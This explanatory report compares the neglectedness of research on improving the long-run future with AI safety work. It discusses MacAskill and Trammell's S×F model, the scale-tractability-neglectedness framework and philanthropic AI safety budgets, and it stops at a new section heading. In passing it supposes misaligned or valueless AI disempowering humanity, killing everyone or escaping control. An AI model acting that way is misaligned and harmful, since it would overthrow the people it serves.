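# How neglected is research on better futures compared with AI safety?

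## What is being compared, and why neglect is thought to matter

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most of all, in deciding what to do now. Most people who act on it try to prevent disasters that would leave almost no future worth having, such as human extinction or a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI). Far fewer ask how good the future will be if humanity avoids those disasters, and whether anyone can make it better. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argued that this question matters about as much as survival does, partly because so little money and so few people go to it.

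In this report, survival work means work to prevent human extinction, AI takeover and other events that would destroy nearly all the future's value. Examples include stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic and research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Better futures work means work to raise the value of the future, assuming humanity avoids such catastrophes. Examples include research on which legal rights AI systems should have, who should be allowed to claim resources beyond the solar system, and what character and values developers should give their models.

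Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell for a research nonprofit, turns the distinction into a formula:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The formula has only these two terms because a future after an existential catastrophe is worth roughly nothing by definition.

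MacAskill and Trammell count anything that locks in a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value as a failure to survive. If they counted only futures worth exactly zero, preventing AI takeover would fall under Flourishing, because a world run by AI with strange goals probably has some value, positive or negative. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that if a valueless superintelligence disempowers humanity, humanity has not survived in this sense, even if nobody dies. Most AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophe, is therefore survival work. A few projects belong partly to both categories, such as choosing an AI's goals so that the future would still go fairly well even if the system escaped control.

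The formula also shows why someone might care about F. With MacAskill and Trammell's illustrative values of S = 80% and F = 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the value of the future, and raising F by one point adds 0.008. They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each variable's shortfall from 100%. Removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe adds 0.0002, while removing 1% of the gap between F and 100% adds 0.0072, 36 times as much. The result depends heavily on the inputs. With S at 20% and F at 50%, reducing the risk of catastrophe adds four times as much as reducing the gap in F by the same proportion. Forethought accepts that the argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely.

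### The three factors

An extra dollar does not always do more good when spent on a bigger problem. The usual method for choosing between problems began with Holden Karnofsky at GiveWell Labs, a research project that became the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) described a search for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the idea quantitative in late 2014. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then adopted it.

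Its three factors have everyday names and exact meanings. Scale is how much good would come from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives, and so how large a proportional increase one more dollar or worker brings. Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

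"Share solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Replacing the extra dollar with an extra worker gives the version for careers.

The case for prioritising neglected problems depends on how returns diminish, because the algebra alone does not favour them. If tractability fell tenfold every time neglectedness rose tenfold, a small field would offer no advantage. The standard claim is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem.

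In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect this. A field might contain many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value. If about as many of them cost around $10,000 to solve as cost around $100,000 or $1 million, then solving each tier costs ten times as much as solving the one below it and yields roughly the same benefit. When people start with the easy problems, each tenfold increase in total spending therefore produces about as much progress as the previous tenfold increase, and the same pattern holds for doublings.

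If progress equals k·ln(r), where r is resources and k is a constant, then an extra dollar yields k/r of progress (the derivative). Here k is tractability and 1/r is neglectedness, and multiplying by scale gives back the three-factor product. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* concludes that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder.

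In an invented example, one field receives $1 billion a year and another $20 million, with equal scale and equal k. Under the rule, an extra dollar yields k/1,000,000,000 in the large field and k/20,000,000 in the small one, or 50 times as much. This advantage shrinks as the gift grows, because the gift itself makes the small field less neglected. A $1 million gift produces about 49 times as much progress in the small field as in the large one, and a $20 million gift about 35 times as much. The 50-fold difference in funding is within the range of Forethought's guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Survival.

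The ratio is very sensitive to the count of the smaller field. If the invented field received $40 million, the advantage would halve to 25, whereas an extra $20 million in the billion-dollar field would hardly change it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* handles this by assuming, without a comprehensive search, that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, because some obscure group is usually working on it.

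A 50-fold advantage also disappears if the small field is 50 times less tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggests that gaps much larger than this are unusual, and MacAskill and Trammell set out the arithmetic. Suppose doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve 10% of it. Spending varies more widely than tractability does. 80,000 Hours puts global health at about $300 billion a year and work against factory farming at under $100 million. So neglect often has the largest effect on a ranking, but a hundredfold range in tractability can still cancel a 50-fold lead, and the argument for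 that range assumes logarithmic returns.

### When the rule fails

If k/r held exactly, the first dollar spent in an empty field would be infinitely productive. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and better futures work is near its beginning.

A new field may need a minimum size before it produces anything, because someone has to learn the subject with no experts to ask, set up an organisation, and work out which questions are worth answering. Feng, a critic of the framework, argues that such fixed costs, along with learning and network effects, make returns in many fields follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. If the invented $20 million field needed $30 million to achieve much, an extra dollar today would do little unless others gave more too, and the 50-fold figure would be meaningless.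 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. In its account of the framework it is less sure, because the first people to look at a problem also find out whether it is worth solving.

Evidence from grantmaking partly supports the optimists. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the first dollars into a neglected field can do an unusual amount of good. Its main example is lead poisoning, which received about $10–15 million a year from philanthropists before the organisation launched a dedicated fund in 2024. That fund spent $42 million in its first year. But in this case there was already an intervention to fund. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. Nobody has a comparable result for the governance of distant galaxies, so the lead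 case provides little evidence about how much good the first dollars do in a field that still has to work out what to do.

Even where returns diminish, they may diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with workers spreading their effort evenly across them. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cut the return on the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, where the k/r rule gives 2. A slower decline would shrink the advantage of a small field. He doubted the effect was realistic, because it comes from the model running out of problems, while real fields tend to generate new questions as they grow.

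Resources that will arrive later count too. Malaria nets last about two years, as 80,000 Hours points out, so the value of another net depends on spending in the same period. A malaria vaccine is a one-off solution, so the relevant r is everything spent on the search for it. Rules for AI rights or for space look more like the vaccine, at least if early decisions last. The right comparison would then use all the money and labour each problem receives before it is settled, and today's budgets are only a rough guide to that total. If the invented small field received $1 billion in total and the large one $20 billion, the ratio would be 20. 80,000 Hours has no general way to estimate future effort.

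MacAskill and Trammell make forecasts that affect the comparison between survival and flourishing in opposite ways. They expect much more spending on survival as people notice the danger, because most people do not want to die. They also expect AI to do a great deal of work on issues that arise late in a period of rapid AI progress, such as deep space governance, and some early human work on those issues to prove irrelevant.

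MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor called leverage, according to a summary on the EA Forum. Leverage describes how the work already under way affects the cost-effectiveness of more work, so it can handle constant or increasing returns. But while a budget is enough to calculate neglectedness, calculating leverage requires estimating the shape of the returns curve, which is about the hardest thing to know for a young field.

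### Criticisms and replies

People also use "neglectedness" in different ways. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, found three meanings in 80,000 Hours' articles: that extra resources would fund more promising projects, that you care about the cause much more than society does, and that few people or dollars currently go to it. This report uses the third meaning, the only one that is a matter of counting. A cause can be neglected in this sense without being neglected in the other two.

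Other people may have good reasons to stay away from a neglected field. If all funders shared the same goals and knew the same facts, they would move money until the last dollar did equal good everywhere, and a field with no money would be one where money achieves little. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, but replies that funders plainly do not share the same goals. Someone who cares about an outcome many times more than the average person should expect to find cheap opportunities there, and society gives little weight to future generations. This reply fits better futures work fairly well, since almost nobody alive has a personal stake in how distant resources are used. However, it does not rule out the possibility that people looked, found nothing useful to do and left.

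*Against neglectedness*, an essay directed at 80,000 Hours, argues that the formula's middle terms carry no information because they cancel, and that any other quantity would work as well in the numerator and denominator. The algebra is correct, so the formula has to be defended on practical grounds. Budgets can be counted, and it is easier to judge what doubling a field would achieve than what a single dollar would. If there is already a direct estimate of the dollar's effect, the three factors add nothing to it.

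The essay's better objection concerns problems, such as developing a vaccine, where the work brings no benefit until it is finished. If a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, each hour counts equally, no matter how much has already been done. 80,000 Hours deals with this by counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Returns then diminish again when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt had argued earlier that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. The objection still holds when people know how much work is needed.

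According to *Against neglectedness*, a few unusual people make most of the progress on a problem, so how well a person fits a field can outweigh any difference in crowding. 80,000 Hours staff replied in the comments that their framework already includes personal fit and lets it change a comparison by a factor of up to 100. For someone choosing a job, that is enough to reverse the invented 50-fold advantage. Feng adds that a field can have plenty of money and still lack people with the right skills. Comparing fields by funding may therefore mislead a researcher deciding where to work, and donors may have the same problem if they compare fields by staff.

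Others object to how neglectedness is used in practice more than to the theory. *Neglectedness is overrated* criticizes effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, for dismissing popular causes as if widespread attention made extra effort worthless. It argues that extra support for large movements would often speed up real change. Coefficient Giving, the funder that began the framework, has moved some way in this direction. It now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and will enter crowded fields when the stakes are high enough.

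The size of any gap also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. For example, a great many people have long worked on the risk of autocracy, but MacAskill and Trammell observe that very few work on preventing military coups carried out with the help of AI. This work is among the most neglected if it is counted separately from the crowded field of defending democracy, though its scale must then be that of AI-enabled coups alone.

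## The estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected

In Forethought's August 2025 *Supplement* to the *Better Futures* essays, which also defines S and F, MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Survival, measured in money and labour and adjusted for quality. If survival work received $1 billion a year, flourishing would receive between $10 million and $100 million. They call the figure "just a rough guesstimate" and don't list budgets, count staff or explain how they adjust for quality.

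That adjustment could greatly affect the estimate. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners for democracy all do work that might improve the long-run future, and counting all of it could make Flourishing look crowded. The adjustment presumably counts only the part of their work that bears on the problems MacAskill and Trammell have in mind, and a reader who counts more of it will get a smaller gap in neglectedness.

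The guess rests partly on an observation about people who already take longtermism and rapid AI progress seriously. Among them, attention and investment have grown a lot for AI safety and for preventing engineered pandemics, but much less for improving the quality of the future. MacAskill is well placed to know this, but insiders can miss investment from outside their group. Lizka Vaintrob (2025), another Forethought researcher, warns in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of this kind, that people often overlook investment from sources they know less well.

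### Latent demand

The rest of the support for the estimate comes from what the wider public wants, and most of it is a forecast that spending on survival will grow as people notice the danger. To show how much untapped desire for survival there is, MacAskill and Trammell use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US government agencies use about the same figure.

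A catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States, with a probability of 0.1 percentage points, gives each American a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The amount they would pay to remove it is:

$10,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000 per person

$10,000 × 330,000,000 people = $3.3 trillion

MacAskill and Trammell say only that the total is over $1 trillion. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley make more cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure from the US Department of Transportation. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives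 only after ten years and is discounted by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion. They project that a decade of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Martin and Pindyck (2019) used the same kind of data in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* and reached a similarly large estimate, finding that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

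These estimates describe what people would pay in principle, and they extrapolate beyond the data. Studies often measure how people value a risk of around 1 in 10,000, and the risk here is ten times as large. A family of four would have to pay $40,000, which many families do not have. People's desire for safety has also led to little spending so far. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and funding to prevent future pandemics rose little even after COVID-19. They attribute this partly to a collective action problem, in which anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden personally but gets a tiny share of the benefit. MacAskill and Trammell expect growing evidence of danger to turn part of the demand into spending, but not the full trillion, and the response to COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent even for that.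 If the demand does not turn into spending, the gap between survival and flourishing will widen less than they expect, though today's gap would be the same.

They see no comparable demand for most kinds of flourishing. Very few people care whether resources outside the solar system go to their best use, or whether a misaligned AI that kills everyone leaves behind a somewhat better future than it might have. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill adds that failures of this kind are hard to notice. Someone picturing utopia might describe a society like today's without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything people now want. MacAskill thinks that such a world could still fall far short of the best feasible future, and that the people living in it might see nothing to fix.

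The demand may be weak but not negligible. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if each American would pay $5 a year for things that improve humanity's long-term prospects but hardly benefit anyone alive, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. The $5 is an assumption. Their example is a survival measure, refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, but the arithmetic would be the same for other ways of improving the future. They also cite a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So people do respond to how good the future might be when prompted, although answering a survey doesn't require them to spend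 any money.

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge an exception in a footnote. Many people want to prevent authoritarian rule, whether it comes from the United States becoming authoritarian or from an authoritarian country being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They reply that a donor who finds one part of flourishing crowded should choose another. But MacAskill also lists reducing the concentration of power among the most promising areas. Public concern about it should make progress easier, but also makes it less neglected, so a range of 10 to 100 times for flourishing as a whole may overstate the gap in the areas where work is most practical.

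### The offset, and what is left

MacAskill and Trammell judge that Flourishing is also 10 to 100 times less tractable than Survival, an estimate they describe as their least certain. Since the two ranges are the same size and have opposite effects, they conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, which means the rest of the argument depends on scale.

With their illustrative S of 80% and F of 10%, the scale ratio was 8 for one-point increases and 36 for equal proportional cuts in the shortfall. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while closing the whole gap in F would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The ratio for proportional cuts comes from a short formula:

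scale ratio = S ÷ (1 − S) × (1 − F) ÷ F

For S = 80% and F = 10%, this is 4 × 9 = 36. The result changes quickly as S and F change because it is the product of two fractions. The pairs that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable range from S = 65% and F = 50%, which gives 1.9, to S = 99% and F = 1%, which gives 99 × 99 = 9,801. They lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of about 100.

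They think the true ratio may be higher still, because the worlds most at risk of catastrophe are probably going badly in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, S is still 80% and F is still 10%. Someone who learns that their work averted a catastrophe should be 95% sure they live in the badly run world, because 38 of every 40 such catastrophes would happen there. Their expected F falls from 10% to 1.9%, so averting the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it seemed. These numbers raise the scale ratio from 36 to about 185.

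The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce far more capability than people now expect, AI takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that survives can also achieve more. The worlds at greatest risk of takeover would then be unusually valuable if they survived. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing but accept that the question is debatable.

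They also argue that something else might replace humanity. They think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans alone died out, and give about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no life from Earth did. If so, a pandemic that killed every human would destroy less of the future's value than it seems to. This does little to weaken the case for AI safety, because an AI that took over and spread through space could take the resources those successors would have used.

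This example combines all three factors. Suppose that doubling the resources for survival work would remove 10% of the risk of catastrophe, and that doubling those for flourishing would close 1% of the gap in F. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the survival doubling adds 0.002 to the value of the future and the flourishing doubling adds 0.0072, or 3.6 times as much. If flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, doubling its resources also costs 10 to 100 times less, so the average new dollar does 36 to 360 times as much good in flourishing as in survival.

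The ends of MacAskill and Trammell's ranges give a much wider spread. The table shows the value of an extra dollar spent on flourishing relative to one spent on survival, treating the three ranges as independent.

| Inputs | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to flourishing | 1.9 | 10 | 1/100 | about 0.2 |
| Their preferred scale, with the other two cancelling | 100 | 10 | 1/10 | 100 |
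| Most favourable to flourishing | 9,801 | 100 | 1/10 | about 98,000 |

The estimates range from survival work being about five times better to flourishing work being nearly 100,000 times better. A range that wide is hard to base a decision on, and MacAskill and Trammell do not rely on it. Their preferred figures imply that flourishing work is about 100 times better at the margin, but they conclude only that it is at least in the same ballpark of priority as survival work. MacAskill says doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that flourishing work is the higher priority.

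The ranges are probably not independent, however. If few people care about an issue, it will receive little money, and it will also be hard to get anyone to act on it. If tractability fell in exact proportion as neglectedness rose, a field 100 times more neglected would also be 100 times less tractable. The two would cancel, and the result would run from 1.9 to 9,801, the same as for scale alone, whether Flourishing was 10 or 100 times more neglected. A careful count of budgets would therefore help a donor only to the extent that tractability does not fall as neglectedness rises.

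### How much of the gap anyone can close

The large ratios for scale count the entire distance between F and 100%, including how civilisations eventually use other galaxies. People alive today may be able to affect only a small part of that. Vaintrob's example is the allocation of space resources. An estimator can cite astronomical stakes, note that almost nobody works on the problem, assume ordinary tractability and give it a very high score, even though work done now can have only a limited effect.

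Vaintrob shows how to exploit the method deliberately. Someone could widen a cause's definition to include neighbouring problems that are 1,000 times more important and that nobody works on. Scale would rise 1,000-fold and neglectedness would hardly change. If tractability can fall by at most 100-fold, as the usual rule of thumb implies, the cause would then look ten times better, even though the money would go to the same project as before. Vaintrob thinks this can easily happen without dishonesty when someone compares a narrow problem with a broad, vaguely defined one. Flourishing is about as broad as a problem can be.

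She proposes scoring only the part of the problem that current methods could plausibly solve. If that part is 1% of the gap in F, and S is 80% and F is 10%, solving it would add 0.0072 to the value of the future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, so the scale ratio would drop from 36 to 0.36. The same adjustment applies to survival, because Vaintrob doubts that any amount of alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If current methods could remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, the ratio would rise to 3.6.

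MacAskill and Trammell may intend their tractability discount of 10 to 100 to cover this limit. If so, the question is whether the discount is large enough. Vaintrob still thinks preparing for very rapid AI progress is more pressing than the usual alternatives, but mostly for reasons that do not depend on this kind of estimate.

### How much less tractable flourishing could be

MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability varies less than neglectedness. They compare an ordinary problem, where each doubling of resources solves 10% of the problem, with a hard one, where each doubling solves 1%. Solving a tenth of the hard problem would take ten doublings, so a field that had received $20 million in total would need about $20 billion. Most problems that people can solve at all are probably easier than that.

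This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a discount as large as 100. If survival is an ordinary problem at 10% per doubling, a problem 100 times less tractable advances by 0.1% per doubling. Solving a tenth of it would take 100 doublings, which would multiply the resources by about 10³⁰. Flourishing could be 100 times less tractable and still be merely hard only if one more doubling would almost completely solve survival. So either the discount should be closer to 10, which would raise the bottom of the range in the table from 0.2 to 1.9, or flourishing is one of the exceptions to the rule. MacAskill and Trammell say those exceptions are problems that are impossible even in theory, like building a perpetual motion machine, or that nobody has a plan for solving, like time travel. They do not think the areas they recommend are like this, which is easy to accept for the character of current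 AI models but harder to accept for the long-run use of distant galaxies.

Their own reasons for pessimism begin with the point that made flourishing look neglected, which is that people do not care about it now. If people already want to survive and just do not know how much danger they are in, telling them may be enough. Getting them to care about something new is harder. Some will actively resist. For example, people might refuse to give AI systems any welfare rights because they would have to give something up, even if granting those rights were the right thing to do.

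Survival work also has more technical fixes that one actor can carry out alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund research on ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, and a company can invest in alignment. Rules on AI rights or space require governments to agree, often across borders.

Against this, MacAskill and Trammell observe that an issue nobody is paying attention to may also have no organised opponents. Someone with a sensible proposal for governing resources beyond the solar system might get it adopted with little resistance. This would be an unusual opportunity, but it depends on the subject staying obscure and may disappear once countries or companies have money at stake.

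They also argue that nobody can be confident that an unexplored area is intractable. Better futures work has many separate parts, and it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless, so some money should go to finding out. This argument supports a modest exploratory budget more clearly than it supports moving a large share of survival funding.

Timing raises two further problems. The first is the forecast that AI will do much of the work on issues that arise late, such as deep space governance, and make some early human work irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often calls for a large discount but say the expected value can remain high even after a 90% cut, which would reduce a ratio of 36, for example, to 3.6. They don't say clearly whether the tractability discount already includes this one, so a reader who applies both may be counting the same problem twice. They add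 that some decisions come early, and that early work can affect when and how people use advanced AI on the later ones. The second problem is that more urgent risks may need attention first. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested this, MacAskill agreed only on the condition that less urgent problems will get enough attention later. He thinks people generally overstate the case for postponing work on them.

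Better futures work may also produce results too late. AI safety and AI governance took many years to become established fields, and superintelligence might arrive before better futures work gets that far. MacAskill and Trammell say that the most neglected areas look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. I find nothing in their paper that resolves this worry for someone who expects AGI sooner.

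### AI safety as a precedent

MacAskill and Trammell are most persuaded by two of their arguments for optimism, both from the history of AI safety. They recall that about a decade earlier, someone worried about AI takeover could hardly work for or donate to anyone except the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Both were very sceptical that the work could achieve much. Since then, researchers have identified more promising approaches, machine learning has advanced enough for people to test ideas on real systems, and founders have set up dozens of organisations that can use money and staff. MacAskill and Trammell say they were wrong, and they expect better futures work to develop in a similar way. Their second argument is for field-building, which means recruiting and training people early so that they can act once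 the useful projects become clearer. They think field-building may still be the main way AI safety work does good.

They propose copying AI safety's method of working on small, present-day versions of a future problem. AI safety researchers study current models, hoping their techniques will carry over to superintelligent ones. Similarly, people could decide what values to give today's AI systems, study how AI affects public reasoning, or help settle who owns the materials from asteroid mining, which might set a precedent for resources farther away.

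The precedent is good evidence that a speculative subject can become a field, but weaker evidence that the field will solve its problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter challenged MacAskill on this, asking whether anyone is safer now than before. Progress requires organisations that can absorb money, but the calculation depends on how much of the problem each doubling of resources solves. AI safety also became a field partly because advances in machine learning, which safety researchers did not plan, made the danger more immediate.

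Choosing AI safety and pandemic prevention as examples also leaves out fields that grew less promising as people studied them. One such field, which falls under Flourishing, is work on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill notes that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless", because the risks are so hard to reduce predictably. This is part of his reason for ranking work on making good futures better above work on s-risks. But it also shows that years of effort on the long-run quality of the future can fail to produce a plan.

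MacAskill and Trammell themselves say it is often hard to contribute to better futures work at present. They think the most important tasks are researching which strategies are promising and founding organisations to pursue them. They advise many other people to build up skills or savings for now, so they can contribute once there are more opportunities. They add that savings may be especially useful here because Coefficient Giving would not want to fund many of these areas.

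## How much money and how many people go to AI safety

Philanthropists expect to put about $1.85 billion into AI safety in 2026, up from about $566 million in 2025. Both totals are sums of the rows in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders. Manifund, a small funder that runs a public grants platform, last updated the bulletin on November 1, 2026, and describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety work.

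| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | A staff member's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit covering several causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
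| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mixed |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the 2025 grants that Coefficient lists publicly under two funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund made 43 worth $85.0 million. The GCR fund's scope is wider than AI, so some of the $85 million may have gone to other work. Its listed total for 2025 also fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks before October 1, 2026, apparently because Coefficient re-dated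 or reclassified some grants.

Coefficient Giving's own figures use different categories. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* says the AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. If the $351 million excludes governance, as the description suggests, the 2025 total was about $490 million. If it includes governance, the $409 million figure is probably too high.

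People at Coefficient have given about $1 billion as the 2026 figure for three different things. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Good Ventures alone to provide about that much for AI, and other donors advised by Coefficient to add more. The job notice gives the same amount for AI and biosecurity together. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and had separately granted more than $150 million for biosecurity. The September figure is the latest and most specific, so the first row of the table is more likely to be too low than too high. For comparison, Coefficient gave just over $1 billion in 2025 to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

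The public database omits so much AI safety funding for 2026 that funding appears to have fallen. The two funds list about $287 million for 2026 so far, against $409 million for 2025. The database leaves out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also leaves out more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these three brings the total to about $527 million, roughly half of what Coefficient expects to commit. Manifund also reports that Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and donating the shares to a malaria charity. Those investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, and it is unclear whether Coefficient counts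 them in its AI total.

Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. The Redwood money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three. Spread evenly, the $138 million that Coefficient committed in these two grants comes to about $58 million a year. Recipients' announcements can also combine several years of funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes money for a safety research group whose goals run to 2028. Part of the jump in 2026 is therefore money that recipients will spend in 2027 and 2028.

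Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, so its commitments have grown more than twentyfold in three years, though the categories may not match exactly. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would now do less than a twentieth as much good as in 2023, if nothing else had changed. Coefficient Giving argues that other things have changed, since transformative AI may arrive within a few years and its staff are finding more projects they are excited to fund. Scale and tractability may therefore have risen while neglectedness fell. A donor who thinks so can reasonably keep giving to AI safety, but the field's small size can no longer be the main reason.

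### The other large funders

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* lists nuclear weapons and biological threats alongside AI as its areas, so Longview's overall totals are not all AI safety. Manifund's $60 million for 2025 comes from a staff member's post, while a later job notice listed over $75 million across all causes. The $200 million for 2026 was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The running total on Longview's website suggests a higher figure. It rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, a pace that would give about $350 million over a full year. Detailed figures cover only a small part of this money. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to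 18 organisations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes far more about its grants. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists nearly every recipient of the $34.33 million it recommended that year. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. In 2026 the main round reached $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is funding $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's share is almost the same as in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the main source of Coefficient's money. The field now has more funds, but it depends on Moskovitz's fortune more than the number of rows in the table suggests.

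The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to assess. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Manifund assumes $250 million for the year, but as of November 1 the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Its definition of resilience includes independent testing of AI models, which is plainly AI safety, but also preparation for natural disease outbreaks. Its wider plan, described in *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, is to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas ranging from curing diseases to jobs. Manifund counts zero for 2025, which is reasonable because the $40.5 million the foundation awarded that December went to 208 community organisations.

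The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors to fund AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia. It takes no money from major AI companies. In an August 2026 job advertisement, it said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants, so "mobilized" may mean money raised but not yet granted.

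### How far to trust the total

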